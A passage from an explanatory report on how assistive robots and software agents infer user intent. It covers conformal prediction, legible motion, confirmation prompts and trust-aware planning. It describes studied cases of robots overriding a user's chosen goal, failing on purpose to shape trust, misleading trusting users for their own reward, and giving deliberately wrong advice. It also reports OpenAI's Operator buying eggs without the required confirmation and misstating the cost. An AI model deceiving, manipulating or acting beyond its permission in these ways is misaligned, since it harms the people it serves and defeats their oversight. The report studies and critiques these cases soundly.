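A device could also produce a short list of goals that is very likely to contain the right one, instead of naming a single goal. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method for making such lists from the probabilities that any intent model assigns to goals, even a badly calibrated model. Suppose engineers record 99 reaches with known goals and note the probability the model gave the true goal one second into each reach. They sort these 99 numbers from highest to lowest, and the 90th is 0.25. One second into each new reach, the device then lists every goal with a probability of at least 0.25.

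If a new reach is like the recorded ones, its true goal will be on the list with a probability of at least 90 per cent. This is because the new reach, when ranked with the 99 recorded ones, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, and in 90 of them the belief in the true goal is high enough for the list. The guarantee does not depend on how good the model is, but a poor model will produce longer lists. If the belief is 0.67 in the cup and 0.33 in the tissues, both are on the list, and the arm should hold back or help only in ways that suit both. If the beliefs are 0.80 and 0.20, only the cup is on the list.

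Engineers can apply the same idea to movements. *GUIDER* cites *Conformalized Teleoperation*, a 2024 paper by Zhao and colleagues, on calibrating the mapping from a simple joystick command to a movement of the whole arm. The aim is for the system to detect when an inferred movement is unreliable.

The 90 per cent is an average over all reaches, so the rate can be lower for some users. If one reach in ten came from people with a strong tremor, the list could include the true goal in only 60 per cent of their reaches and 93 per cent of everyone else's, and the average would still be about 90. The guarantee also covers only one check per reach. A device that made a new list twenty times during a reach could leave out the true goal at least once in far more than 10 per cent of reaches.

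The proof fails if new reaches differ systematically from the recorded ones, because a new reach is then no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. This could happen when students provide the recordings and a person with a spinal cord injury uses the arm, or when the same user gets tired. It could also happen if the engineers recorded the reaches with the assistance switched off, since Aronson and Short found that people steer differently when a robot is helping.

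The most serious case is a goal the device has no model of. Suppose every recorded reach was for a known object, but at home one reach in five is for something else. Even if the device's lists still included the true goal in 90 per cent of reaches for known objects, they would include it in only 72 per cent of all reaches, because the device cannot list a goal it doesn't model. The lists would not look any less certain. For example, if the device had put the probability that the user wanted the cup at 0.80 when it made its list, a user heading for the sink would get a list with only the cup on it.

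Engineers can discover this problem in advance if they record what people do at home, including reaches for things the model lacks. If 12 of the 99 recorded reaches were for unlisted goals, the model's belief in the true goal would be zero for all 12, so the 90th-highest belief would also be zero. The device would then have to list every goal in its model, and the list would still include the true goal less than 90 per cent of the time. Some versions of conformal prediction keep adjusting the threshold during use to hold the long-run error rate near its target as behaviour changes. After each reach, they need data on what the user wanted, which the device may never get if the user gives up on the sink and lets the arm go to the cup.

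## Robots that show or state their guess before acting

Someone steering towards the sink knows that the cup is the wrong goal, even if the robot's probabilities don't reflect the mistake. If the robot revealed its guess soon enough, the user could correct it before the arm had moved far. The robot can do this through its movement, on a display, or by proposing an action and waiting for approval.

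### Movements that give the guess away

When the cup and the tissues stand side by side, Liu and colleagues make the arm swing out to the side of the object it has inferred, so that the user can see which one it is. Roboticists call such a movement *legible*. At each step the program picks the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\big[\lambda\,\mathcal{L}(a) + Q(a)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}(a) = \log \pi(a \mid g^*) - \log \max_{g \neq g^*} \pi(a \mid g)$$

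Here $g^*$ is the most likely goal, and $Q$ is the negative of the distance left to that goal after the action. The noisy-rational model gives $\pi(a \mid g)$, the probability that a user who wanted $g$ would move the arm this way. The legibility score $\mathcal{L}$ is high for a movement that makes sense for the inferred goal but much less sense for its closest rival. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much efficiency the robot gives up for clarity.

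Suppose the cup and the tissues are both 50 cm ahead of the gripper, with the cup 4 cm left of the centre line and the tissues 4 cm right of it. The robot can move 5 cm and predicts that the user wants the cup.

| Next step | Progress towards the cup | Progress towards the tissues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight at the cup | 5.00 cm | 4.93 cm | 0.07 cm |
| 30 degrees to the left | 4.47 cm | 4.03 cm | 0.44 cm |

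If $\beta$ in the noisy-rational model is 1 per centimetre, the last column is also the legibility score. The swerve makes half a centimetre less progress but scores six times as high, and the robot chooses it once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.5.

The robot's confidence affects only its weight in the blend, not how clearly it signals a goal. The user's weight is 0.6 while the robot's belief in the leading goal is below 0.6, and falls to as little as 0.2 as the robot becomes certain and the arm gets close. A user can therefore sense the robot's doubt only from how hard the arm pulls. If the user lets go of the joystick, the robot takes full control.

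In a simulation, 20 people steered a dot towards one of two neighbouring targets. The program paused halfway and asked them whether the robot had understood their intention and which target it had inferred. In separate trials, they rated the robot on ten-point scales.

| $\lambda$ | Said the robot understood | Named the inferred target correctly | Intuitiveness | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
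| 0 | 38% | 54% | 3.90 | 4.25 |
| 5 | 96% | 96% | 6.70 | 7.00 |
| 10 | 99% | 99% | 8.35 | 6.95 |

Without legible motion, people correctly named the robot's target only slightly more than half the time. The strongest legibility setting was the most intuitive, but some participants found it overly assertive.

Fifteen people then used a real arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 cm apart. Legible motion raised the intuitiveness score from 5.08 to 8.25 and reduced average joystick input by 27 per cent. Reaches took 12 per cent longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9), so total input per reach fell by only about 18 per cent.

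These results show that people can read the robot's guess, but that is only part of catching a wrong one. The direct route in the simulation took at least 11 seconds, so the question came more than 5 seconds into the movement. Liu and colleagues did not test cases in which the robot was confidently wrong, but they warn that clear, forceful help could make such a mistake harder to ignore. A user might notice the mistake sooner but still have to overrule an arm whose commands have a weight of up to 0.8, and no opposing push can do that in a linear blend. Swerving may also fail to show which of two objects the robot has guessed when both are on the same line of approach, which they did not test either.

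### Showing the target and the path

A robot can show its guess on a display instead of taking a detour to reveal it. Brooks and Szafir gave 27 people an augmented-reality headset, which overlays images on the wearer's view. One group saw no information about the robot's plan. Another saw a sphere around an object once the robot's estimated probability that the user wanted that object passed 0.5. The third saw the sphere and a series of ghostly grippers along the robot's planned path.

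Brooks and Szafir predicted that people who could see the robot's intentions would be more willing to give up control and would find the system easier to use and more predictable.

| Prediction | Measure | No display | Goal only | Goal and path | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More willing to give up control | Share of each successful grasp with no user input | 33% | 39% | 58% | Only with goal and path |
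| Easier to use | Usability score out of 100 | 63 | 65 | 77 | No |
| More predictable | Rating out of 5 | 2.22 | 2.26 | 3.15 | Only with goal and path |

The usability scores differ in the same direction as the other measures, and a 14-point difference could easily fail to reach statistical significance with so few people in each group.

Showing the goal alone had almost no benefit. One likely reason is that an arm sometimes has to move away from its target, such as when a joint reaches its limit, and a user who sees only the sphere marking the goal may take this for a mistake. Participants in Liu and colleagues' study did benefit from learning the goal through motion. But the objects in that study stood so close together that the goal was hard to guess, whereas Brooks and Szafir spread four objects across a table.

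Brooks and Szafir didn't measure whether the display helped people catch wrong guesses, and people may also leave the controls alone because they aren't paying attention.

Displays can also help users send clearer signals. One motorised hand brace for stroke survivors uses muscle activity to infer whether the wearer wants to open, close or relax the hand. Bars of lights show its current probabilities for opening and closing. In a method called *reciprocal learning*, engineers alternate between updating the brace's classifier and having the wearer practise with the lights. Of five stroke survivors, two improved and the other three did no worse. Wearers may have learned to produce muscle patterns that were easier to tell apart.

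The purpose of this design is for the user to adapt. Aronson and Short's participants also adapted to a robot's assistance, but they had to work out what it was doing from its movements. A wearer who can see the probability of "open" rise can learn more directly what the classifier responds to. This may take practice, though, and a result from two people out of five doesn't show who would benefit.

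### Proposing an action and waiting

A robot can also state its guess about what the user wants. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that does this on a two-armed robot with wheels. The user steers the robot with a 3D mouse while vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text, predict the user's intent in the background. An intent is one of eight skills combined with the object or place it applies to, such as pouring into a pot. Other skills include picking things up, driving to a landmark and pressing a button.

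One model first lists plausible intents from the scene, leaving out impossible actions such as putting something down with an empty gripper. As with VOSA's camera-based list of goals, no programmer has to name the objects in advance. A second model then chooses from the list based on a series of recent images. The program marks the objects and the gripper in these images and adds an arrow showing which way the gripper is moving.

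The program tests its confidence by asking the model the same question several times in parallel. If too few answers agree, the robot stays silent and the user keeps steering. If enough agree, the robot announces the action aloud and the user accepts or rejects it with a key press. If the user accepts, another model fills in details such as the target object, and the robot performs the skill and hands control back. If the user rejects the action, the program adds the rejection to the history it gives the model next time. The model's instructions include an example in which a user who stopped the robot from taking a comedy book probably wants the thriller instead.

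Thirteen people tried CASPER on three tasks with two to five steps each, such as taking a jar of pasta from a shelf, driving to a table and pouring the pasta into a container. They also did the tasks without help and with two older methods. One infers the target from how close the gripper is to each object, and the other uses those distances to update its estimate of the target over time. Because the older methods support only grasping, CASPER selected the skill for them.

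| Method | Tasks completed within the time limit | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 76.4% | 256 s |
| Closest object | 40.3% | 248 s |
| Belief from distances | 45.0% | 253 s |
| CASPER | 88.9% | 219 s |

Both older methods did worse than no assistance. In a separate test on recorded movements, they relied on the gripper's movement towards nearby objects and made mistakes such as predicting that the user wanted to pour pasta into a box of sweetener. Because people rarely put pasta in sweetener, CASPER's models predicted the pan instead.

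On a standard workload questionnaire, CASPER scored significantly better than unassisted steering on every scale except how well participants thought they had performed. Liu and colleagues attribute the exception to CASPER's occasional wrong inferences. In interviews, participants generally liked the system, but several called it slow. One said it sometimes failed partway through a task and "led to a state where it was harder to control the robot". A user who approves an action by name isn't told how the robot will carry it out, which is the information that mattered in Brooks and Szafir's study. One user of the belief-based method worried about being hit, asking "Would it accelerate towards me".

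All 13 participants in the CASPER study were able-bodied, and Brooks and Szafir and the study of legible motion report no participants with disabilities. Only the hand-brace experiment does, and it tested practice with a display rather than whether users could detect wrong guesses. People who tire quickly might value CASPER's savings in effort more than the 13 participants did, or find its key presses harder.

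### Agreement is weak evidence of being right

Removing CASPER's confidence test raised the share of wrong predictions, however much of the user's steering the model had seen. In one case, the gripper was moving somewhere between a basket and a bag. CASPER made no proposal at 40 time steps, but by 100 it had enough evidence to predict correctly.

However, repeated answers from one model are not independent evidence. Suppose a model chooses between two intents, and the program queries it five times and accepts a proposal only if at least four answers agree. If each answer independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right, an accepted proposal is right 79 per cent of the time. But if the model is always right in 60 per cent of scenes and always wrong in the rest, the program accepts every proposal and 40 per cent are wrong.

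In *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation*, Du, Bowman and colleagues (2026) showed a small commercial model short first-person kitchen videos and asked it five times for a ranked list of ten possible next actions. On one set of videos, the majority's first choice was right only 16 per cent of the time. The share of answers that agreed differed from the share that were correct by an average of 60 percentage points. For a single answer without voting, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 24 points.

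Predicting anything a person might do next in a kitchen is much harder than choosing from CASPER's short list, and Du and colleagues tested only one model. Still, their result shows that how often a model's answers agree can be a poor estimate of how often they are right, so a designer who requires four matching answers out of five can't assume that about 80 per cent of proposals will be right.

The way a program combines the answers also determines what the user has to respond to. In an example from Du and colleagues, the program keeps only actions with a confidence of at least 0.39. Majority voting leaves three candidates, including the right one, so a robot would have to ask the user to choose. Weighting the votes by the model's stated confidence leaves only the right action, while comparing the candidates in pairs leaves only a wrong one. Using a single answer without voting leaves no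 action to propose. Du and colleagues did not test a robot or its users, so these interactions are hypothetical.

### When the leading guess keeps changing

A proposal is also of little use if the robot has changed its guess by the time the user answers. In one recording from *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control*, a vision-language model's leading guess among five instructions changed 24 times. The paper also cites Du and colleagues for the claim that leading candidates switch back and forth over time, but their experiment measured disagreement between repeated answers about the same video, not changes over time.

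The researchers smoothed the guesses with the same kind of belief update that Jain and Argall used for joystick commands. At each step, they assumed a 90 per cent chance that the user still wanted the same thing and a 2.5 per cent chance that the user had changed to each of the other four instructions. The smoothing reduced the 24 switches to two. Across all their test recordings, the rate of wrong switches fell from 3.84 to 1.05 per cent, while accuracy stayed at about 79 per cent.

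Smoothing made the predictions more stable but also made the model overconfident. An earlier adjustment had cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 39.7 to 7.6 percentage points, and smoothing raised it to 17.3. Smoothing can also delay the response when the user really changes their mind.

The study's main proposal concerns a different weakness. A robot may know what the user wants but be bad at doing it. The researchers therefore set the robot's weight to

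$$w = \sigma\big(5(\alpha\beta - 0.4) - \delta\big)$$

In this formula, $\alpha$ is the confidence in the user's intent and $\beta$ is the robot's confidence in its own ability. To estimate $\beta$, the program generates four possible movements and checks how smooth they are and how closely they match. The term $\delta$ runs from 0, when the robot's planned movement is in the direction the user wants, to 1, when it is in the opposite direction. The function $\sigma$ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1.

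| Confidence in intent | Confidence in ability | Disagreement | Robot's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.74 |

The second row shows the benefit of the method, because a rule based on intent alone would have given the robot a weight of 0.92. In the last row, the user pushes directly against the robot but can't overrule it, so a skilled robot that is confident about the wrong goal would keep control.

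Twelve people used a robot arm to move and stack small objects. They succeeded in 92 per cent of trials with this method, 44 per cent when the weight depended only on confidence in the intent, and 83 per cent without assistance. The lead over unassisted control was 44 successes to 40, in 48 trials each, and may be due to practice because participants always did the unassisted trials first. Chance can't plausibly explain the much larger lead over the intent-only rule. The study reports no participants with disabilities.

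### The current action and its purpose

A robot may recognise an action and still not know how to continue it. Someone picking up an apple could be about to put it on a plate, drop it in a basket or hand it to a guest. In *I See What You Want*, Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a vision-language model to describe both the current action and the "mission" it serves, using 5,500 robot recordings labelled with both. The operator reads the predicted mission and, if it is right, approves it as the instruction for a second model that finishes the job.

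For recordings outside its training data, the model's descriptions of missions had an average similarity of 0.82 to the correct ones, compared with 0.56 for the best of the other models. Similarity is an imperfect measure here because a wrong description can use nearly the same words as the correct one, as with "put the apple on the plate" and "put the apple in the basket".

The model also reached most of its score before the operator had moved. At the start of an action, when it had only a first view of the scene and a list of completed steps, the similarity for missions was already 0.78, and it rose to only 0.85 near the end. The model seems to rely heavily on what people usually do in such a scene. This lets the robot make proposals early, but it will probably work less well for users who want something unusual, who most need the chance to reject them.

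Jia and colleagues also tested the system on a real arm with five tasks, five times each. Operators spent 35 per cent less time steering than when GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, predicted the mission. The system's predictions took about 0.7 seconds, and GPT-4o's took more than 3. But the robot then worked more slowly than a skilled operator, so less steering did not always make the task faster. The model has no calibrated measure of confidence, so the operator must decide whether each proposal is right.

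### Getting a more informative command

The robot can also make it easier for the user to reveal the goal, instead of revealing its own guess. How much the robot can learn from a command depends on which control mode the user is in. If the cup and the tissues are equally far ahead, one to the left and one to the right, the robot can tell which one the user wants from a sideways command but not from a forward one.

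Gopinath and Argall (2020), in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, built a program that chooses the control mode for this purpose. It simulates a movement both ways along each direction and projects how the belief would change. The score for a direction is

$$D = w\,(\Gamma\,\Lambda\,\Omega) + (1 - w)\,\Upsilon$$

where $\Gamma$ is the highest probability any goal would then have, $\Lambda$ is the sum of the differences between all pairs of goals, and $\Omega$ is the gap between the top two. $\Upsilon$ measures how fast the probabilities would move apart if the user continued. Gopinath and Argall set $w$ to 0.5. The program adds up the scores of the directions in each mode and selects the mode with the highest total.

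Suppose the robot assigns equal probabilities to two goals, and a sideways movement by the user in either direction would change them to 0.8 and 0.2, while a forward movement would leave them equal. The product $\Gamma\Lambda\Omega$ is then 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.29, for each sideways movement and zero for each forward movement. The robot would therefore put the user in sideways mode and wait for the next command.

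In a pilot with eight people, this significantly reduced button presses. It helped most with the more limited interfaces and the more complex tasks. Participants could choose when to ask the robot to select a mode, and they mostly asked early in a task, when the robot had the least information about their goal.

The method avoids a weakness of hindsight optimisation, which is that it never acts to gain information. It also interrupts the user less than a spoken question would, because the user answers with a movement they may need to make anyway. But the most informative mode is not always the most useful one. If that mode controls sideways movement, a user who has to go forward first must either switch back or move sideways early. The method also chooses only between listed goals, so if the sink is not listed, a user heading for it could give a very informative command that points to the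 wrong object.

### What asking costs

Asking for confirmation lets the user stop a wrong action before it starts, but it takes time even when the robot has guessed correctly. Suppose asking takes 2 seconds and undoing a wrong action takes 20. If users catch every wrong proposal, asking saves time whenever the robot would otherwise be wrong more than 10 per cent of the time. If the mistake is harder to undo, such as pouring soup over a laptop, asking is worthwhile at much lower error rates.

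Users may also start approving proposals out of habit, because if a robot is right 95 per cent of the time, approving everything nearly always works. If users approved half of the wrong proposals, the break-even error rate in the example would rise from 10 to 20 per cent. If they approved nine in ten, asking would never save time. Neither the CASPER study nor Jia and colleagues report how often users approved a wrong proposal. Experimenters could measure this by planting wrong proposals among correct ones, much as Huang's laboratory planted wrong walking modes, and repeating the test after weeks of use.

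Liu and colleagues' legible arm makes it even easier to approve the robot's guess, because the user only has to let go of the joystick. A user may let go because they understand the movement and can rest while the robot finishes, but they may also let go because their hand is tired. In both cases the robot takes full control, even if its guess is wrong.

The robot may receive the wrong answer. If a puff means yes and a sip means no, a user whose sips register as puffs 10 per cent of the time will accept one in ten of the wrong proposals they try to reject. Asking twice and acting only on two yeses would reduce this to one in a hundred if the errors are independent, but it would also double the effort of accepting a correct proposal. CASPER's participants answered on a keyboard, which many people who need an assistive arm can't easily use.

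A powered leg usually has no time to ask the wearer to confirm its guess. Jia and colleagues' model takes 0.7 seconds to make a prediction, more than three times as long as the shortest error that made the walker in Huang's pilot feel unstable. The leg would have to state its guess well before the wearer reached the stairs. Some devices already have key fobs that let the wearer make the choice at that point, but the wearer has to remember to press the button.

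## A robot that plans around its user's trust

A robot arm can correctly infer that its user wants the left of two bottles and still move towards the right one, because its program scores that bottle higher. Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues built an arm that does this as long as it predicts that the user will give way (*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, 2017). They object that shared autonomy usually treats the user's choice of goal as correct, although a user may steer towards an unstable grasp or stack a heavy item on a fragile one.

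### When to insist and when to yield

The program treats each push of the joystick as evidence of which bottle the user wants, then chooses the arm's movement itself. If it scored only the outcome, it would always go to the better bottle and ignore the user. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the score for every step in which the arm seems to be heading for a different bottle from the user's.

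The program has to estimate the user's current goal and their *adaptability*, $\eta$, which is the probability that they switch to the robot's goal after seeing the arm move towards it. Both are hidden, so the program chooses its actions by solving a form of *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard model for planning when some relevant facts are hidden.

The better bottle is worth 11 points and the other 10, and each step of disagreement subtracts 0.32. Suppose six steps remain, the user can tell at once where the arm is going, and the robot must either insist throughout or yield throughout. If it insists, the expected number of steps in disagreement is $(1 - (1-\eta)^6)/\eta$, or six if $\eta$ is zero.

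| Adaptability $\eta$ | Expected steps in disagreement | Points for insisting | Points for yielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 9.08 | **10** |
| 0.25 | 3.3 | 9.95 | **10** |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | **10.37** | 10 |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | **10.57** | 10 |
| 1 | 1.0 | **10.68** | 10 |

The robot doesn't know $\eta$ at first, but it can estimate it by disagreeing with the user for a step and watching what they do. If it starts by treating the five values in the table as equally likely, its average estimate is 0.5. The estimate falls to 0.25 if the user clearly sticks to their bottle once, and to 0.17 if they do so twice, which gives the robot a reason to yield.

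The robot can still insist despite this penalty. Six steps of disagreement subtract 1.92 points, so if the programmer had made the better bottle worth 12 points, the robot would score higher by insisting, even against a user who never gives way. The robot can also insist because it recognises stubbornness late. Some of Nikolaidis and colleagues' simulated users were completely stubborn but began by pushing forward, which is consistent with wanting either bottle. By the time the program had inferred that they were stubborn, the arm was so close to the robot's bottle that the robot kept going.

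### An experiment in changing people's minds

Fifty-one people used the arm to clear two bottles from a table. Each person said which bottle they wanted the robot to take first, and the researchers then set the other as the better bottle. For one group the arm always went to the better bottle, for another it followed the user, and for the third it planned around the user's adaptability. Everyone did the task three times.

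In at least one trial, 12 of the 16 people using the planning arm ended up at the bottle they had not chosen, and 9 did so in the last trial. Only 2 of the 17 people whose arm followed them changed bottles. The planning arm therefore scored significantly higher on performance than the arm that followed its user, and significantly lower than the arm that always went to the better bottle.

But Nikolaidis and colleagues gave the higher score to whichever bottle the participant had rejected, so the performance score only counts how often the arm ended up at that bottle. They say the scores stand in for a real difference, such as one bottle being too heavy. The experiment shows that an arm can get many people to change their choice, but not that the change made them better off.

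On a five-point scale, people rated their trust in the planning arm at 3.94 on average, significantly higher than for the arm that ignored them. The arm that followed its user was rated highest, but not significantly higher than the planning arm. With 16 and 17 people in these two groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss of trust. The researchers told only these two groups that the robot had "a mind of its own", so people in the remaining group may have been quicker to think their arm was malfunctioning.

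### Learning how trust rises and falls

Adaptability is a fixed trait in this model, but a user's trust changes with the robot's successes and failures. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) includes trust in the robot's planning as a hidden quantity between 1 and 7. The robot clears three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Whenever it reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or pick up the object themselves.

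This *trust-POMDP* has two parts that Chen and colleagues fitted to data from 222 people, who watched videos of the robot online and rated their trust after each object. The first part predicts the next level of trust:

$$\theta_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\alpha_e\theta_t + \beta_e,\ \sigma_e)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is trust before the robot's attempt, and $\alpha_e$, $\beta_e$ and $\sigma_e$ depend on the outcome $e$, such as dropping the can. In the data, successes raised trust and failures lowered it, with larger drops among people who had trusted the robot more.

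The second part predicts whether the person will leave an object to the robot:

$$P(\text{leave it}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b\,r_S + (1-b)\,r_F)}}$$

The person's estimate of the robot's chance of success is $b$, which depends on their trust. The rewards for success, $r_S$, are 1 for a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. The rewards for failure, $r_F$, are 0, −4 and −9. If the person steps in, the reward is zero. The formula gives these probabilities of leaving each object to the robot:

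| Person's estimate of the robot's chance of success | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 27% | 5% |
| 0.75 | 68% | 62% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 71% | 80% | 86% |

Trust matters little when the robot moves the bottles but a great deal when it moves the glass, so the robot does best by moving the bottles first to build trust. Chen and colleagues compared this robot with one that ignored trust and took the glass first, in an online experiment with 201 people and a laboratory experiment with 20. The robot that planned around trust earned significantly more points in both. People also stepped in to save the glass from it less often, by 31 per cent online and 71 per cent in the laboratory.

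The robot never failed in these experiments, so every human intervention was a mistake. Raising people's trust brought it closer to the level that the robot's reliability justified.

### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues then assumed that the robot would drop the glass nine times in ten. Leaving the glass to the robot would then earn −7.8 points on average (0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9), so the person should step in. They also let the robot fail on purpose with any object, and cut the reward for moving a bottle from 1 point to 0.3.

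The best policy under the learned model has the robot start with the can to test the person's trust. If the person steps in, the program infers that their trust is already low. If they leave the can to the robot, the program infers that they trust the robot too much, and the robot then deliberately fails with the bottles so that they will step in when it reaches for the glass.

Failing with all three bottles loses the robot at most 0.9 points, so it is worthwhile if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to save the glass. With the original reward of 1 point per bottle, the increase might have to be as large as 38 percentage points.

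No participant tested this policy. In 10,000 simulated runs it averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a policy that maximised trust. That is evidence against maximising trust, but it doesn't show how much deliberate failure helped, because the policy wasn't compared with one for the same robot without the option to fail. The result also depends on what else the robot can do. Chen and colleagues' robot can't speak and has to attempt every object that remains on the table. A robot that could leave the glass to the person would avoid the loss without dropping anything.

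*Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2020) proposes a gentler version, in which the robot can signal with a movement that it can't do something instead of failing at it. The method also rewards the robot when the person estimates its abilities accurately, measured by the overlap between the estimated and true probabilities of success and failure. If the robot succeeds with a glass 10 per cent of the time, the overlap is 0.2 when the person expects 90 per cent and 0.9 when the person expects 20 per cent. In a shopping task with 28 people, the method earned more points, and there was some evidence that people trusted the robot more. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) likewise recommends revealing the conditions under which a robot may fail, and suggests structured first sessions in which users experience its limits before they use it alone.

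### Users who take the robot's actions at face value

Chen and colleagues assume that the robot and the person want the same thing. Losey and Sadigh drop that assumption in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019). In their example, a person and a robot are setting a table, and each would rather the other carried the plates. The robot can carry two plates at a time but brings only one. If the person assumes the robot isn't trying to influence them, they conclude that carrying plates must be hard for it and fetch the rest.

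In one version of the example, a robot that didn't exploit the person's uncertainty would carry all four plates, for a reward of 2.4 to itself and 4 to the person. The misleading robot carries one plate and the person carries two, which raises the robot's reward to 2.8 and lowers the person's to 2. The robot misleads the person because it maximises its own reward using a model of how a trusting person learns, not because anyone programmed it to deceive.

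Misleading a person does not always harm them. When Losey and Sadigh simulated a robot and a person pushing a table, the robot first pushed it the wrong way to get the person to take over, and both did better by the simulation's measures. They suggest that a similar method could keep patients active in rehabilitation, where too much assistance is a common problem. In their study, ten people balanced a pendulum on a screen with a robot that sometimes unbalanced it deliberately. People did more of the work than with a robot that always helped, but the pendulum stayed upright less of the time. They were also less likely to think the robot wanted it upright (3.45 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.60 for the robot that always helped), although it did. Yet they felt they understood the two robots about equally well.

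A robot can also learn to exploit distrust. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) simulated a robot that advises a person whether to wear protective gear. If the robot is programmed to expect distrustful people to do the opposite of what it recommends, it may deliberately give them the wrong advice. To counter this, the researchers add an extra reward for actions that gain trust.

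A robot that influences people may also lose more of their trust when they meet it repeatedly. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) had 30 people drive a simulated car while a robotic car merged into their lane, 20 times with each of three controllers. Median trust, out of seven, was 5 for a car that behaved predictably, 2 for one that kept drivers uncertain so that they would yield, and 3 for one that switched between the two. Drivers and merging cars compete for space, so these results may not apply to an assistive arm. But Nikolaidis and colleagues' three trials per person were probably too few to detect a gradual loss of trust.

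### Testing the argument for steering

The argument for steering someone towards another goal needs three premises: the robot knows which goal is better, the user's choice is a mistake, and the user would endorse being guided.

Nikolaidis and colleagues assume that the robot ranks the goals correctly. Their program allows for uncertainty about what the user wants and how readily they adapt, but not about the scores of 11 and 10. In the example, disagreement loses about 0.63 points at an adaptability of 0.5. If there were some chance that the scores were the wrong way round, insisting would be worthwhile only when the robot's ranking was right at least 82 per cent of the time. A designer would have to measure how often it is right, which is easier for the weight of a bottle than for what someone would like to drink.

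The user's choice of the left bottle may be sound even if the program ranks the bottles correctly. Suppose the right bottle is easier to grasp, but the user needs the left one first because it holds the water for a tablet they have to take now. The left bottle might then be worth 15 points to them. The program has no variable for the tablet, so it still compares 10.37 points for insisting with 10 for yielding, and the arm still moves to the right bottle. The checks that Zurek and colleagues built for unlisted goals wouldn't help, because the left bottle is on the list and the user's commands fit it perfectly.

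If the user gives way, the program records 11 points and raises its estimate of their adaptability, so it has more reason to insist again. A user with a strong reason to resist may keep pushing until the robot yields, which gives them some protection. But persistence also depends on physical strength and on the interface. A user whose hand tires, or whose sips sometimes register as puffs, could look adaptable without having changed their mind.

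Whether users would endorse being guided is largely untested. Nikolaidis and colleagues asked people whether they trusted the arm and had collaborated well with it. These ratings don't establish that someone would choose an arm that steers them. Javdani and colleagues' users tended to prefer more control even when it made them slower. Endorsement also requires knowing what the robot is doing, and the people balancing the pendulum misunderstood what theirs was doing. A rehabilitation patient could agree in advance to a robot that sometimes makes an exercise harder. An owner could also agree to deliberate failures, but once they know that a dropped bottle is a warning about the glass, a light or a sound would give the same warning with less mess.

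### When the user's goal would physically fail

The case for steering is much stronger when the user's plan won't work. Nikolaidis and colleagues show a user guiding the arm into an unstable grasp, which makes the task fail. Engineers can test grasps hundreds of times and measure how often each one holds, so the robot's ranking of grasps is well supported. The user presumably wants the bottle to stay in the gripper, so the disagreement is about how to pick it up rather than which bottle to take. An arm that always followed its user would drop the bottle, and someone with limited movement might be unable to pick it up again.

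Suppose the user's grasp holds 40 per cent of the time and another grasp of the same bottle holds 95 per cent. Moving the gripper a few centimetres to the better grasp would more than double the chance of success and still let the user choose the bottle. Nikolaidis and colleagues say their method could extend to choosing grasps, though they tested it only on choosing between bottles.

The user may still have a reason the robot doesn't know about, such as wanting the handle to face their stronger hand. If there is time, the robot could show the user that the grasp is likely to slip and let them decide, much as CASPER's users accept or reject a proposed action. Steering without asking is easiest to justify when the object is about to fall and the damage would be permanent, as with a full glass that is already slipping.

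## Which failures carry over to software agents that act for people

Software agents are programs that make bookings, buy things, write code or operate a computer for someone. Like assistive robots, they guess what their users want. Most of them rely on a large language model, which reads the request and everything that has happened so far and proposes the next step. A surrounding program, called a *harness*, carries out the step and returns the result to the model.

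### Eggs nobody ordered

In February 2025, Washington Post technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". Operator was an early agent that worked through its own web browser. Fowler gave it his address and logged it in to grocery delivery services, where he had saved his credit cards. He reconstructs what happened next in his column, which the NZ Herald republished.

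Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but the site had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told Operator that it could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator switched to Instacart, and Fowler left his computer. A few minutes later he got an alert from his credit card app, because Operator had bought a dozen eggs. They cost $13.19, and a tip, a bag charge and fees for delivery, priority and service brought the total to $31.43. The AI Incident Database's page on Operator gives the same total, but Operator reported $19.68.

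OpenAI's rules required Operator to get the user's confirmation before any purchase, and the company told Fowler that it had made a mistake. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether Operator took "find" to mean "buy" or lost track of the request. Either way, a working confirmation step would have stopped the purchase.

According to AARP, OpenAI says ChatGPT's later agent mode also asks permission before buying anything. But Operator already had that rule when it bought the eggs, so the rule protects users only if the agent follows it reliably. A payment record comes too late to stop an unapproved purchase. Luitel (2026) points out in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* that such tracking doesn't help in these cases.

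### Misreading a request and exceeding its scope

Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel Friday's hotel booking, and there are two. If the agent cancels the wrong one, it has misread the request. If it cancels the right one and then also cancels the flight because the trip seems to be off, it has exceeded its *authorised scope* (what the user has permitted it to do), even if it is right that the user no longer needs the flight. Asking which booking the user meant would have prevented the first mistake, but preventing the second requires a limit that applies however confident the agent is about what the user wants.

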